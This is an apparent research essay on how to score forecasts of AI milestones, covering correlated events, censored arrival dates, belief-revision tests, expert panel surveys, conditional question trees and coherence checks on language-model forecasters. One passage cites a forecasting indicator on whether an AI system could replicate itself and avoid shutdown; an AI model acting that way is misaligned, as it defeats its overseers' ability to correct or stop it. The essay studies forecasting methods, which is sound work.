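The Dawid–Sebastiani score does worse here, although it was the strongest substitute in most of the correlation tests. Its ratio is 0.44, so it needs about 32 histories. The milestones are yes-or-no events, so they are far from normally distributed.

These figures are for showing that one forecaster scores better on average. Rejecting the independence forecast takes fewer histories, because it gives a precise probability, only 25%, that the three milestones agree. An analyst could reject it if the milestones agreed in at least four out of six histories. This would happen 3.8% of the time if independence were true and 80% of the time if the common-driver forecast were true.

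AI development provides only one history. Repeating a survey every year would not produce 21 independent histories, because the same advances and investments carry over from one year to the next. Adding milestones would help, though correlated milestones don't count as separate histories. With only three milestones, no outcome could reject independence at the 5% level, because all three have a 25% chance of agreeing even if they are independent.

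## Milestones with dates, open questions and revised forecasts

A single history of AI development provides more evidence if it records when each milestone arrived as well as whether it did. Dates also make scoring harder, because some milestones will still be open on any scoring date and forecasters will revise their forecasts in the meantime.

### Several deadlines, one distribution

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts about once a month. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The median estimate was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

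These are three points on one distribution, $F(t)$, the probability that the milestone has arrived by date $t$. Subtracting neighbouring points gives 10% for the period up to 2027, 10% for 2028–2030, 40% for 2031–2040, and 40% for later or never. The question also has to define arrival. Many panelists with low forecasts pointed out that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so the date depends on whether publication or the award counts as arrival.

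Suppose a forecaster gives another milestone a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040, and it arrives in 2026. The questions for all three dates resolve yes, with logarithmic scores of 2.30, 0.92 and 0.22, a total of 3.44. Scoring only the 10% that the forecaster gave to the interval in which the milestone arrived yields 2.30.

| Arrival | Sum of three logarithmic scores | Logarithmic score for the interval | Sum of three Brier scores |
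|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 3.44 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| 2028–2030 | 1.24 | 1.20 | 0.41 |
| 2031–2040 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Later or never | 2.23 | 1.61 | 0.81 |

The logarithmic score for the interval in which a milestone arrives equals the joint logarithmic score for the 2027, 2030 and 2040 questions. If the milestone arrives by 2027, it has certainly arrived by 2030 and 2040, so the later questions add no penalty to the joint score. Scoring the three questions separately and adding the scores counts one error several times, as it does with correlated milestones.

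Unlike forecasts for separate milestones, the marginal forecasts for a set of deadlines determine the joint forecast, because a milestone reached by one deadline has also been reached by every later one. The sum is therefore strictly proper for the interval probabilities, and an organiser can use it to rank forecasters. But its size is misleading as evidence. A rival who gave 20%, 60% and 90% would beat the first forecaster by 1.22 on the sum, which looks like odds of 3.4 to 1. The correct odds are 2 to 1, because the rival gave twice the probability to the interval that occurred.

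The sum of the Brier scores over the deadlines is called the ranked probability score. It is proper because each Brier score is proper, and it gives credit for near misses. Someone who gave 10%, 10% and 20% for the three deadlines would have the same interval score of 2.30 for an arrival in 2026, but a ranked probability score of 2.26 instead of 1.21, because most of their probability was on dates after 2040.

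The choice of deadlines affects this score. Adding deadlines in 2028 and 2029 would give the near term more weight. With a deadline at every moment, the sum becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measured in years, and every year counts equally.

Some LEAP questions ask forecasters for the dates by which an event reaches set probabilities of having happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034 that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The usual proper score for such dates is the pinball loss. If the event comes later than the stated date, the loss is the gap in years times the stated probability. If it comes earlier, the loss is the gap times one minus that probability. For these three dates, the total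 loss if the event came in 2027 would be $0.75 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 7 = 4$.

A forecast of when a milestone will happen also has to allow for the possibility that it never does. In the eighth wave of its survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work and costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming that it happens, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

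Multiplying by 0.8 turns these into overall probabilities of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is in the late 2050s, not 2050. These figures are approximate, because the medians of separate answers may not match any one expert's forecast.

### Milestones that have not arrived

Medical statisticians have long dealt with studies that end before every patient has had the event of interest. They call a case right-censored when the event time is known only to be later than some date. An AI milestone still open on the scoring date $c$ is right-censored in the same way.

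The right-censored logarithmic score uses the density $f$ if the milestone has arrived, and the survival probability, $1 - F(c)$, if it has not:

$$S(F, y) = \begin{cases} -\ln f(y) & \text{if it arrived at } y \le c, \\ -\ln\left(1 - F(c)\right) & \text{if it had not arrived by } c. \end{cases}$$

The forecaster who gave 40% by 2030 would score $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ if the milestone had not been reached by the end of that year. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) includes a proof that this score is strictly proper for survival forecasts under one of its definitions. But with a single scoring date, it tests a forecast only up to that date. Two forecasters who give the same probabilities through 2030 get the same score, even if one expects the milestone in 2031 and the other in 2080.

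A general recipe for other scores comes from Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*. It is to censor the forecast in the same way as the outcome, and then apply an ordinary proper score. For the CRPS, this means stopping the integral at the scoring date:

$$\int_0^c \left(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le s\}\right)^2 ds.$$

Suppose the same forecaster made the forecast at the start of 2026 and spread the probability evenly within each interval. At the end of 2030 the score is 0.22 years if the milestone hasn't arrived, and 1.72 years if it arrived at the end of 2027.

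The cut-off is easy to get wrong. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed the Survival-CRPS as a proper score. It stops at the scoring date for open milestones but uses the full CRPS for those that have arrived. Jonkers and colleagues cite later work showing that this score need not be proper. Probability placed after the scoring date adds to the penalty only if the milestone arrives before that date. Forecasters can avoid this added penalty by moving that probability to the day after scoring. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance that the milestone will arrive twenty years after the scoring date would save $0.5^2 \times 20 = 5$ years of penalty this way whenever it arrives before scoring.

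Scoring only the milestones that have already happened creates a stronger bias in the same direction. Suppose two of ten milestones arrive within a year. One forecaster had given each of the ten a 60% chance of arriving that year, and another had given each 20%.

| Milestones scored | Short-timeline forecaster (60%) | Long-timeline forecaster (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the two that arrived | 1.02 | 3.22 |
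| All ten | 8.35 | 5.00 |

The long-timeline forecaster was exactly right about the rate but looks three times worse on the arrivals alone, which is the forecaster's dilemma again.

A list of resolved questions has a similar bias even if nobody selects them deliberately. A question about whether something will happen by 2030 can resolve yes in 2026 but usually can't resolve no until the end of 2030. Early on, the resolved questions with distant deadlines are therefore mostly ones that resolved yes, which favours forecasts of short timelines. Including the open questions with a censored score fixes this.

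Organisers also need to keep to their definition of arrival. On June 12, 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this as a restriction on an initial release, because the models were already out. The milestone therefore stayed open, and someone who had given it a 25% chance of arriving by 2028 would have had a censored logarithmic score of at most $-\ln 0.75 = 0.29$. Loosening the definition after the event would have counted the milestone as an early arrival and rewarded forecasters with the shortest timelines.

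If a milestone hasn't been reached after a while, that is little evidence for or against forecasters who expected it late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert gave a 5% chance that three companies with at most five employees each would reach valuations of $10 billion by the end of 2027. The score for that interval is 0.05 if this doesn't happen and 3.00 if it does.

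These methods assume that when observation ends is unrelated to when the milestone would have arrived. This holds if the scoring date is fixed in advance, but not if a benchmark's makers retire it because models are about to reach the top score. Retirement then ends observation just when the milestone was likely to arrive, so cutting off the score at that date would penalise forecasters who correctly expected the milestone soon.

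Organisers should not fill in missing dates from each forecaster's own distribution either. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, Yanagisawa (2023) extended four standard scores to censored data and proved them proper under certain conditions. According to Jonkers and colleagues, some of these scores need weights based on the correct distribution of event times, which nobody has in practice. When Jonkers and colleagues took the weights from the forecast being scored, the true forecast sometimes ranked below a wrong one.

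The same method works for a joint forecast given as an ensemble of trajectories. The analyst replaces every date after the scoring date, in the trajectories and the outcome, with the scoring date, then calculates the energy score as usual. Suppose a forecaster submits two equally likely trajectories for milestones A and B. The fast one has A in 2027 and B in 2028, and the slow one has A in 2033 and B in 2036. A arrives in 2028, and B is still open when the forecast is scored at the start of 2030. The slow trajectory becomes (2030, 2030) and the outcome becomes (2028, 2030). The fast and slow trajectories are 2.24 and 2 years from the outcome, and 3.61 years from each other, so the score is $2.12 - 0.90 = 1.22$ years.

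### Several forecasts of one question

When a question stays open for years, each person makes a series of forecasts. The simplest approach is to score only the last one. Another, which Metaculus uses, is to average the score over the whole time the question is open, with each forecast counting until the person replaces it. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which uses the forecast in effect at one set time.

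Suppose a question is open for ten months and resolves yes. One forecaster says 70% throughout, while another says 30% for nine months and 95% in the last. The second has the better logarithmic score on the final forecast (0.05 against 0.36, where lower is better), but the first has the better time-averaged score (0.36 against 1.09). Scoring only the final forecast rewards whoever knows most at the end, often from reading the news. Time averaging rewards being right early and updating quickly, so it is more useful when people need early warning. However, a forecast left unchanged for ten months is still only one judgement.

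Averaging scores over time can encourage misreporting when a question can resolve early. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving in each of two years if it has not already arrived, so the honest first-year forecast that it will arrive within the two years is 36%. If the organiser averages only over the time the question was open, the first-year forecast determines the whole score when the milestone arrives that year, and half of it otherwise. The first-year forecast with the best expected score is then 47%, so this method again rewards forecasters for exaggerating how soon the milestone will arrive.

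Metaculus prevents this by counting each day between an early resolution and the planned closing date as a score of zero. Every day then has the same weight whatever happens, so the first-year forecaster has no reason to exaggerate.

### Testing the revisions themselves

Forecasts of distant milestones may not resolve for decades, but their revisions are available now. A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of what they expect to give tomorrow, because a forecaster who expected a higher average should raise the probability today. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test from this property.

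They measure movement by the squared change in the probability, and uncertainty by $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For a coherent forecaster, the two are linked:

$$E\left[(p_{t+1} - p_t)^2\right] = p_t(1-p_t) - E\left[p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})\right].$$

On average, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty. No uncertainty remains once the question resolves, so a forecast that starts at $p$ has a total expected movement of $p(1-p)$. A forecaster who starts at 30% should have squared revisions that add up to 0.21 on average, including the last jump to 0 or 1.

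Suppose the news is equally likely to move this forecaster to 60% or to 0%, after which the question resolves.

| Course of the forecast | Probability | Sum of squared revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30% → 0% | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 30% → 60% → 100% | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 30% → 60% → 0% | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| Average | | 0.21 |

All three courses are coherent, though none has a total of exactly 0.21. For a single question, the test can reject only extreme movement. Augenblick and Rabin's bound implies that a coherent forecaster who starts at 30% has at most a 5% chance of a total above about 2.48. Reaching that total would take sixteen swings of 40 percentage points. The bound is conservative, but reaching even the true limit would probably take several large reversals.

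Too little movement on a single question is almost no evidence that a forecaster is incoherent. Suppose a forecaster starts at 30% and lowers the probability by three points a year for ten years because the milestone has not arrived. The squared changes add up to only 0.009, but the forecasts can still be coherent, because the milestone's arrival would have caused one large jump.

The test is more useful with many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters and nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found 20% more movement in the forecasts than reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and uncertainty reduction were nearly equal once the researchers removed rapid fluctuations that looked like trading noise.

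A forecaster can pass the test without being well informed. In the three-milestone example, the common-driver forecaster revises the probability of the third milestone as the first two resolve, and the total movement averages 0.25. The independence forecaster stays at 50% until the third milestone resolves, so its total is always exactly 0.25. Both pass, although only the first accounts for how the milestones are related. The test detects overreaction and some kinds of underreaction, but it doesn't detect a forecaster who ignores relevant news entirely.

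It also doesn't apply directly to a median date. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moves from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his co-authors define this as AI that a leading company would keep even if it had to lay off all its human software engineers to do so. Their reasons for the change include faster growth in the length of tasks AI can complete and a lower estimate of the length required. By August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported slightly shorter timelines again.

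Two revisions of a forecast date in the same direction don't show that the forecaster failed to anticipate the trend, and there is no natural limit to how many years a revision can move the date. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a coherent forecaster can produce any series of expected values if the range of possible outcomes is wide enough.

Medians can also drift predictably. If a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always between six and seven years, so the median date moves back a year for every year the milestone doesn't arrive. A coherent forecaster could therefore keep predicting that AGI is twenty years away, as in the old joke. It is better to track the probability of arrival by a fixed date.

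### What the expert panel's repeated questions can show

LEAP was designed to track how people's forecasts change. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe a panel of 339 experts, with superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and members of the public for comparison. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of opinion from noise.

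The eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, in the summer of 2025. Participants forecast how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of people who took part in both waves.

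| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Matching participants across survey waves matters because many drop out. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% fewer experts completed the second wave than the first. A change in who answered could otherwise look like a change of mind. Even with matching, the people who stay may differ from those who leave.

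The average shifts were small, but some individual shifts were larger. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one point. If half a panel moves from 30% to 50% and the other half moves from 50% to 30%, the average doesn't change, but each person has a squared revision of 0.04. The revision test therefore needs individual forecasts, not averages. Since panelists gave a probability for each level, the institute could use Augenblick and Rabin's version of the test for questions with several possible answers, which adds up movement and uncertainty across those answers.

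Two waves would still be weak evidence. Augenblick and Rabin advise using their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 75 revisions of 20 percentage points. The panel is large enough to supply that many, but everyone on it saw the same nine months of AI news. If progress was surprisingly fast, hundreds of people may have raised their forecasts for the same good reason, and the test could wrongly indicate that they share a bias.

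Random error in the answers would also count as movement. If each answer contains a random error of about 10 points, unrelated from one wave to the next, the expected squared revision rises by 0.02, half as much as a real 20-point change would add. Researchers need several waves to separate this noise from real updating, or a repeat survey so soon after the first that little could have changed. News can also arrive while a wave is open. On May 8, three days before the eighth wave closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on a measure of AI task length that was at 1.5 hours when the wave opened. People who answered in the first and last weeks of that wave had different information, so a fair comparison of their forecasts requires the date of each answer.

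Some LEAP questions are about the panel's own future opinion. The AGI question resolves when most panelists agree that AGI exists, which could be well before or after AI meets the definition. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* makes a similar criticism of an earlier question, which asked what share of panelists would describe progress as rapid in 2030. The organisers presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. They corrected the wording but said that the main findings still held. The distinction also affects how to interpret revisions, because someone can change their forecast of the panel's vote without changing their mind about the technology.

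The eighth wave's AGI dates could start a series of comparable forecasts. The published highlights of the next two waves cover AI's risks and benefits and report no repeat of the AGI question. The second set of highlights appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. If later waves repeat the question, it would be most useful to ask for the probability that AGI arrives by each of the same few calendar years every time. Those answers would allow both a censored score and a revision test. A new median date alone would allow only the score, using the censored pinball loss that Jonkers and colleagues derive.

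## Conditional questions and the branches that never happen

Testing a view of how milestones are related requires a joint forecast. For ten yes-or-no milestones, a complete joint forecast contains 1,023 separate probabilities, because there are 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes and their probabilities must sum to 1. Hardly anyone would provide that many, so practical methods collect fewer and use an assumption to fill in the rest.

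### Four ways to obtain a joint forecast

An organiser can build a tree of conditional questions, asking forecasters for the probability of milestone A, then of B if A occurs and of B if it doesn't, and so on. For ten milestones, a complete tree has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 questions, so it is no shorter than the full list. It becomes short only if the organiser assumes that each milestone depends on just the one before it, which leaves 19 questions.

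That assumption introduces some error in the three-milestone example, where B has a probability of 0.82 if A occurs and 0.18 if not. A tree that links C only to B, using the same two probabilities, puts the probability of all three milestones occurring at $0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.82 = 0.336$, while the correct figure is 0.365. The expected joint logarithmic score is 1.636, compared with 1.573 for the correct forecast and 2.079 for independence. The shortened tree therefore provides nearly 90% of the benefit of modelling dependence.

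A common-driver model for ten milestones needs 21 numbers: the probability of a fast world, and each milestone's probability in a fast world and in a slow one. It fits the three-milestone example perfectly only because the example assumes a common driver. Forecasters also need a shared definition of "fast", and a single driver can't represent two milestones that compete for the same computing power.

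Marginals plus a correlation matrix take 55 numbers. This format suits benchmark levels and revenues better than yes-or-no events. If one milestone has a probability of 5% and another 50%, their correlation cannot exceed 0.23, so a forecaster who writes down 0.5 has given an impossible forecast. Correlations between pairs also don't determine the full joint forecast, so the "never exactly two" forecaster could match every pair correctly and still be wrong.

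Simulated draws avoid the counting problem, since simulating ten milestones takes little more effort than simulating three. But estimates that depend on rare conditions are imprecise. If a condition has a 2% chance, it holds in about 20 of 1,000 draws, and a conditional probability of 50% estimated from those 20 has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

| Method | Numbers needed for ten milestones | Main weakness |
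|---|---|---|
| Every combination, or a complete tree | 1,023 | Far too many for people |
| Tree in which each milestone depends on the one before | 19 | Forgets earlier outcomes |
| Common driver with two states | 21 | Allows only one source of dependence |
| Marginals and correlations | 55 | Leaves yes-or-no patterns undetermined |
| Simulated draws | A model to simulate | Few draws for rare conditions |

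The common-driver model is probably the best starting point for human forecasters, who can then answer a few conditional questions directly to check whether the model's answers look right to them.

### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the most thorough attempt to collect conditional forecasts about AI. The researchers wanted nearer-term questions that would inform forecasts of whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

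They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability for the distant question, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that probability. Most interviews traced one path of increasingly strong warning signs, originally at 2030, 2050 and 2070. A team of question writers turned the results into 75 questions with precise resolution criteria.

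To choose among the questions, eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each. Five people who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions in their place. Thirteen questions went into a longer survey, including two from a forecasting platform and two drawn at random from the low-ranked ones. Superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these.

The study measured a question's value by how much its answer would reduce uncertainty about the distant one. Let $H(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is the logarithmic score that someone who believes $p$ expects to receive. For a distant outcome $U$ and an indicator $C$, the share of uncertainty that the indicator removes is

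$$\frac{H(P(U)) - P(C)\,H(P(U \mid C)) - P(\text{not } C)\,H(P(U \mid \text{not } C))}{H(P(U))}.$$

It is the expected improvement in the logarithmic score from learning about $C$, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. In the three-milestone example, learning whether A occurs removes 32% of the uncertainty about B.

Most of the AI questions fell far below that. Among those resolving by 2030, the superforecasters' top question was whether AI systems would be preventing many people from voting, moving freely or using their money. Knowing the answer would remove 3.6% of the uncertainty on average. Most of this average came from one respondent, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which works out at 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven averaged about 0.5%.

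Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were, on average, nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. This comparison somewhat favors the interviews, because platform users choose questions for many reasons and the superforecasters who rated the final questions had also helped select them. No difference between individual questions in the main survey was statistically significant.

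Seven superforecasters then gave probabilities for all 16 combinations of four indicators, plus the risk of extinction in each, which makes a full joint forecast of five yes-or-no events. Their average risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four indicators occurred and fall to 0.3 times if none did. The starting value had risen from 0.25% in the earlier survey to 0.94%, almost entirely because of two people. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether news from the intervening months or thinking through the combinations had changed their minds.

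The published averages also show how a group's joint forecast can go wrong. The eight superforecasters gave the top 2030 indicator an average probability of 16% and, on average, expected it to multiply the risk of extinction by 13.4. Multiplying these figures makes the probability of both the indicator and extinction about 2.1 times the probability of extinction, which is impossible. The survey checked each person's answers for this error, but averages of coherent answers can still contradict each other. Averaging each person's joint probabilities first and calculating the conditional forecasts from those averages avoids the problem.

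A less demanding format is the conditional pair, in which forecasters estimate the probability of one event if another occurs and if it doesn't. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) uses these pairs to link the extinction question to each of four indicators. Together with the marginals, the pairs supply nine independent numbers, compared with 31 in a full joint forecast, because no question involves two indicators at once. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* extends the format to numbers and dates, so a forecaster could give one distribution for a milestone's arrival date if an export control passes and another if it doesn't.

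Conditional forecasts can also show where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking someone else's set of questions and filling in one's own probabilities. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions resolving by 2030 that would bring them closer together. One of the best asked whether evaluators would find that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. If these forecasts are right, even perfect scoring of the questions resolving by 2030 would leave most of this dispute unsettled.

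### Scoring only when the condition occurs

The usual way to score a forecast of B given A is to wait for A. If A occurs, the organiser applies an ordinary proper score. If it doesn't, the question is void and everyone gets zero. For a forecaster who reports $p$ and believes the conditional probability is $q$, the expected Brier score is

$$P(A)\left[(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the ordinary expected Brier score, so the rule is strictly proper as long as the forecaster gives A some chance of happening.

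Scoring a conditional forecast only when its condition A occurs does not create the forecaster's dilemma, in which scoring people only after a dramatic event rewards exaggeration. The honest answer for the probability of B given A is 0.82, and this is also the best report. If an organiser instead asked for the marginal probability of B but scored it only when A occurred, the best report would still be 0.82, although the honest answer would be 0.5.

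But the score does not measure the forecast for the other branch. Suppose an optimist gives B a probability of 0.82 whether or not A occurs. The table shows the expected Brier scores under the true probabilities.

| Forecaster | B if A occurs | B if A doesn't | Expected score if A occurs | Expected score if A doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common driver | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Optimist | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.148 | 0.557 |
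| Independence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

If A occurs, the common-driver forecaster and the optimist tie on the conditional question under any proper score, whether or not B happens, because they gave the same probability for B given A.

Asking for the marginal probability of B as well doesn't fix the test when there is only one history to score. The optimist's marginal forecast is 0.82 and the common-driver forecaster's is 0.5. If A occurs, B probably will too, so the optimist's marginal forecast scores better on average, 0.148 against 0.250. The optimist's mistake shows up in histories where A fails, but we will observe only one history of AI development, and A may occur in it.

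Rare conditions give forecasters little reward for careful work. If condition A has a 5% chance of occurring, an error of 20 percentage points in the conditional forecast adds only $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.002$ to the expected penalty. Forecasters still get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, but only by a small margin. Prediction markets have a similar problem because, as Alexander notes, they have to refund everyone's money if the condition fails.

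Organisers can also make a scoring rule improper by averaging only over the questions whose conditions occurred. Suppose a contest asks for the probability of C given A and of C given B, and divides each forecaster's total score by the number of conditions that occurred. Each question gets half the weight when both conditions occur, which happens mostly in fast worlds. This overweights slow worlds, so the report with the best expected score for C given A falls from 0.82 to about 0.77. Adding up the scores, or dividing by the number of questions asked, keeps the rule proper.

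### A conditional probability is not a causal effect

In the three-milestone example, the probability of B is 0.82 if A happens and 0.18 if it doesn't, but A has no effect on B. Both depend on whether the world is fast. If a government forced A to happen, the probability of B would stay at 0.5, because forcing A would provide no evidence about whether the world is fast. Statisticians write this as $P(B \mid \text{do}(A))$, the probability of B if someone brings A about.

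In Alexander's political example, forecasters expect a weak economy in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. That could be because a weak economy helps the opposition win and then persists, in which case voting differently would not improve it.

In the conditional trees study, McCaslin and colleagues did not require their indicators to cause anything. The superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.8 times its usual value if no aligned artificial general intelligence (one with the intended goals) existed by 2070. They may have reasoned that such a world probably has no artificial general intelligence of any kind. Their answer makes sense as a warning sign, but it would be a bad reason to stop alignment research.

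Forecasters can get from conditional to causal forecasts by also asking about common causes. In a fast world, B has a probability of 0.9 whether or not A occurs, and in a slow world, 0.1. Averaging over the two worlds gives 0.5 either way, which correctly shows that A has no effect on B. Alexander suggests leaving this to AI forecasters, but choosing which variables to hold constant is harder than he makes it sound, because holding constant something the policy changes would hide part of the policy's effect.

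Some forecasting software already separates the two kinds of question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to ask one kind about how the world might turn out and the other about choices they control. No score can test the causal answer for a choice nobody makes. An organisation that makes the same choice many times could choose at random. This would break the link between the choice and background causes, making the conditional probability equal to the causal one, but governments are unlikely to set AI policy at random.

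### Checking forecasts before anything happens

Even if a branch never happens, a forecast for it can be checked against the forecaster's other answers, without waiting for any outcome. For example, someone might give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, B given A 0.82, and B given not-A 0.5. The forecast for A and the two conditional forecasts imply a probability of $0.5 \times 0.82 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.66$ for B, not 0.5, so at least one of the four answers has to change.

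Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured the size of such contradictions by arbitrage, the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. The trader bets under a rule that pays the improvement in logarithmic score. If the forecaster's probabilities are $F_i$, the trader chooses replacements $r_i$ to get

$$\max_{r}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i \left[\text{Log}(F_i, \omega_i) - \text{Log}(r_i, \omega_i)\right],$$

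where $\omega$ runs over every logically possible set of outcomes. The measure is zero for a coherent forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The trader's best replacements are 44.95% and 55.05%, which beat the forecaster's total logarithmic score by 0.010 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues counted a margin of 0.01 or more as a failed check. Arbitrage is possible here because, for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better in every possible outcome.

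The study ran ten kinds of check on forecasters built from eight language models of 2024, using 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 generated from news articles. Each check grouped related questions, such as A, B given A, and both A and B. The study then compared the average arbitrage with the Brier score once the questions had resolved. A positive correlation in the table means less coherent forecasters were also less accurate.

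| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional: $P(A) \times P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Two conditional steps in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Marginal equals the average of the conditionals | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Error rate on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

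The conditional checks tracked accuracy best, which is encouraging for using them on questions that resolve in decades. But the correlations come from only 12 to 14 forecasters, several of them versions of the same model, and the highest of many correlations is probably partly luck. Better models also tend to be better at everything, and a knowledge test that involves no forecasting (last row) tracked accuracy nearly as well as the ten checks combined.

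Paleka and colleagues tested whether making forecasts more coherent also makes them more accurate, by building a forecaster that replaced a model's answers with the trader's. The answers became more coherent on the checks the forecaster used, but not reliably on other checks, and they did not reliably become more accurate. So coherence seems to be more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it.

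The three-milestone example shows why. The independence forecaster gives each milestone 0.5, every conditional 0.5, each pair 0.25 and all three 0.125. Coherence checks establish only that a set of answers could describe some possible world, so these answers pass every check even though they don't describe the actual world.

A forecaster can exploit this deliberately. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes picking the winner of an even election and making every other forecast as if that result were certain. In the three-milestone example, a forecaster could assume a fast world and give each milestone 0.9. These answers are coherent, but their expected total Brier score is 1.23, much worse than the 0.75 expected from honest answers. However, all three milestones occur 36.5% of the time, and then this forecaster scores 0.03 and beats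 everyone who honestly answered 0.5. Under a proper score, honest forecasts do best on average, but they don't always finish first. A joint score has the same weakness, since this forecaster gave all three milestones occurring a probability of 0.729.

### How AI forecasters handle combinations and conditions

AI systems can answer hundreds of related questions, so they are the obvious candidates for producing joint forecasts, but early results were poor. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated test of AI forecasters. Half of its questions paired two events from the same source, and the model had to give the probability of each of the four combinations of outcomes.

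This format can detect dependence. For two milestones from the running example, the average Brier score over the four combinations is 0.162 for the common-driver forecaster and 0.188 for the independence forecaster.

On ordinary questions, the superforecasters' median scored 0.096 and the best model 0.122. With the combination questions included, the figures were 0.076 and 0.130, so the gap doubled. The superforecasters had not answered the combination questions themselves. Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts together, as if all events were independent, and the superforecasters still beat every model. A weak grasp of dependence therefore can't fully explain the models' poor results, because the human figures contained no judgement about dependence. Many random pairs are also close to independent, which makes this a better test of combining probabilities than of knowing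 how events affect one another.

Those models are long out of date. Alexander wrote in November 2026 that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. But he reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. They would not guess whether it was better than an average smart person. The institute is preparing a benchmark that should give a clearer answer within months.

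The most interesting idea in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is to use a world that researchers can replay. The paper uses the strategy game Freeciv, in which computer-controlled civilisations build cities, develop technology and fight. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and predict its state at intervals up to turn 270. Researchers can restart the game from a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

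The design separates three quantities that are hard to tell apart in real history. $P(Y)$ is the ordinary forecast. Researchers can check $P(Y \mid X)$ by collecting many games and looking at those in which X happened naturally, although the first release did not include this. They can check $P(Y \mid \text{do}(X))$ by editing a saved game so that X happens and then playing on.

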